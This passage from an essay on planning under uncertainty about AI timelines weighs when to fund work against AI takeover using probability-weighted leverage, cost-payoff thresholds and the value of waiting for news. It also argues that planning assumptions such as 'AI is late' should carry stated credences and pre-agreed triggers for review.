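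Two of them roughly estimated one part of the question, the value of a future in which AI does not seize power. Both thought this value would be highest if AI research is fully automated in 2035, and 30% to 50% higher than if that happens in 2027. They worried more about a small group taking control if AI comes very early, and more about the influence of authoritarian states if it comes in 2045. On these estimates, someone trying to prevent an AI takeover should focus on the 2027 scenario only if their work would reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more there than in the 2035 scenario.

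They think experienced researchers who can start immediately may well meet that condition. Donors probably don't, because it is hard to spend a large sum usefully in a year or two. The researchers say their numbers are guesses, and their two estimates of the future's value for the same arrival date differ by a factor of three to five. The two sets of estimates give much closer ratios between dates, and this argument depends only on those ratios.

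The next step is to multiply leverage by probability. If late AI has a probability of 30% and early AI 70%, money aimed at late AI is the better choice only if it would do more than 70/30, or about 2.3, times as much good in a late scenario as money aimed at early AI would do in an early one. Some people who expect early AI add that work done for an early date usually remains useful if AI is late, and that the reverse is less often true. This reduces the loss from wrongly expecting early AI. For example, a training programme that produces its first graduates in 2034 is no help if AI arrives in 2028, but a safety test written in 2027 may still be useful in 2040.

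### A threshold for acting

If a project pays off only in a stable world with late AI, it is worth doing when the credence in that world exceeds the project's cost divided by its payoff. For a project that costs 10 and pays 100, that threshold is 10%. The 4–36% range for the joint scenario leaves the decision open, because the project loses 6 on average at the bottom of the range and gains 26 at the top. Even the narrower ranges, which start at 7%, include the threshold.

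A planner can often change the project more easily than the credence. If the project also paid 5 in every other world, the threshold would fall to about 5%. Cutting the cost from 10 to 4 instead would lower the threshold to the bottom of the range, and nobody would need to argue about the credence. If the same money could earn 25 for certain elsewhere, the threshold would rise to 25%, and most of the range would fall below it.

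News is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision. The network's figures are 47% with a slowdown agreement and 13% without one, and this project is worth doing in both cases. A planner therefore gains nothing by waiting to learn whether there will be an agreement, even though that question is one of the most informative available. If the project cost 15, the planner would want to go ahead only after an agreement. Acting now would then earn 3.6 on average, and waiting would earn 0.17 × (47 − 15), or about 5.4, so waiting would be better if the delay cost less than the difference.

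### When an assumption turns into a belief

Someone can sensibly spend a whole career working on a scenario they consider unlikely. A campaigner who gives late AI a 20% probability may still be right to work only on what would help in that case, if the work is effective enough. But after a few years of writing plans that begin with "assuming AI is late", the campaigner may forget that this is an assumption. Colleagues who work on the same plans share it, so it can come to feel like common knowledge although nobody has argued for it.

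The productivity forecasts may be a small example of this among experts, and the high-emissions climate scenario that many researchers came to call "business as usual" was a large one. Labels such as "baseline" and "central case" encourage the mistake because they sound like claims about probability. A ministry could instead print the condition and its credence beside the result. For example, it could write that debt will equal 110% of national income in 2050 if AI is late and no major shock occurs, and that it considers this condition 20% likely. Stating the credence would immediately lead readers to ask about the other 80%.

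It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would end the assumption. A city that plans its schools around late AI could agree to reopen the plan if unemployment among recent graduates passes a stated level, or if AI comes to do half the work in two named occupations. Officials should write those conditions down while they can still easily imagine the alternatives.
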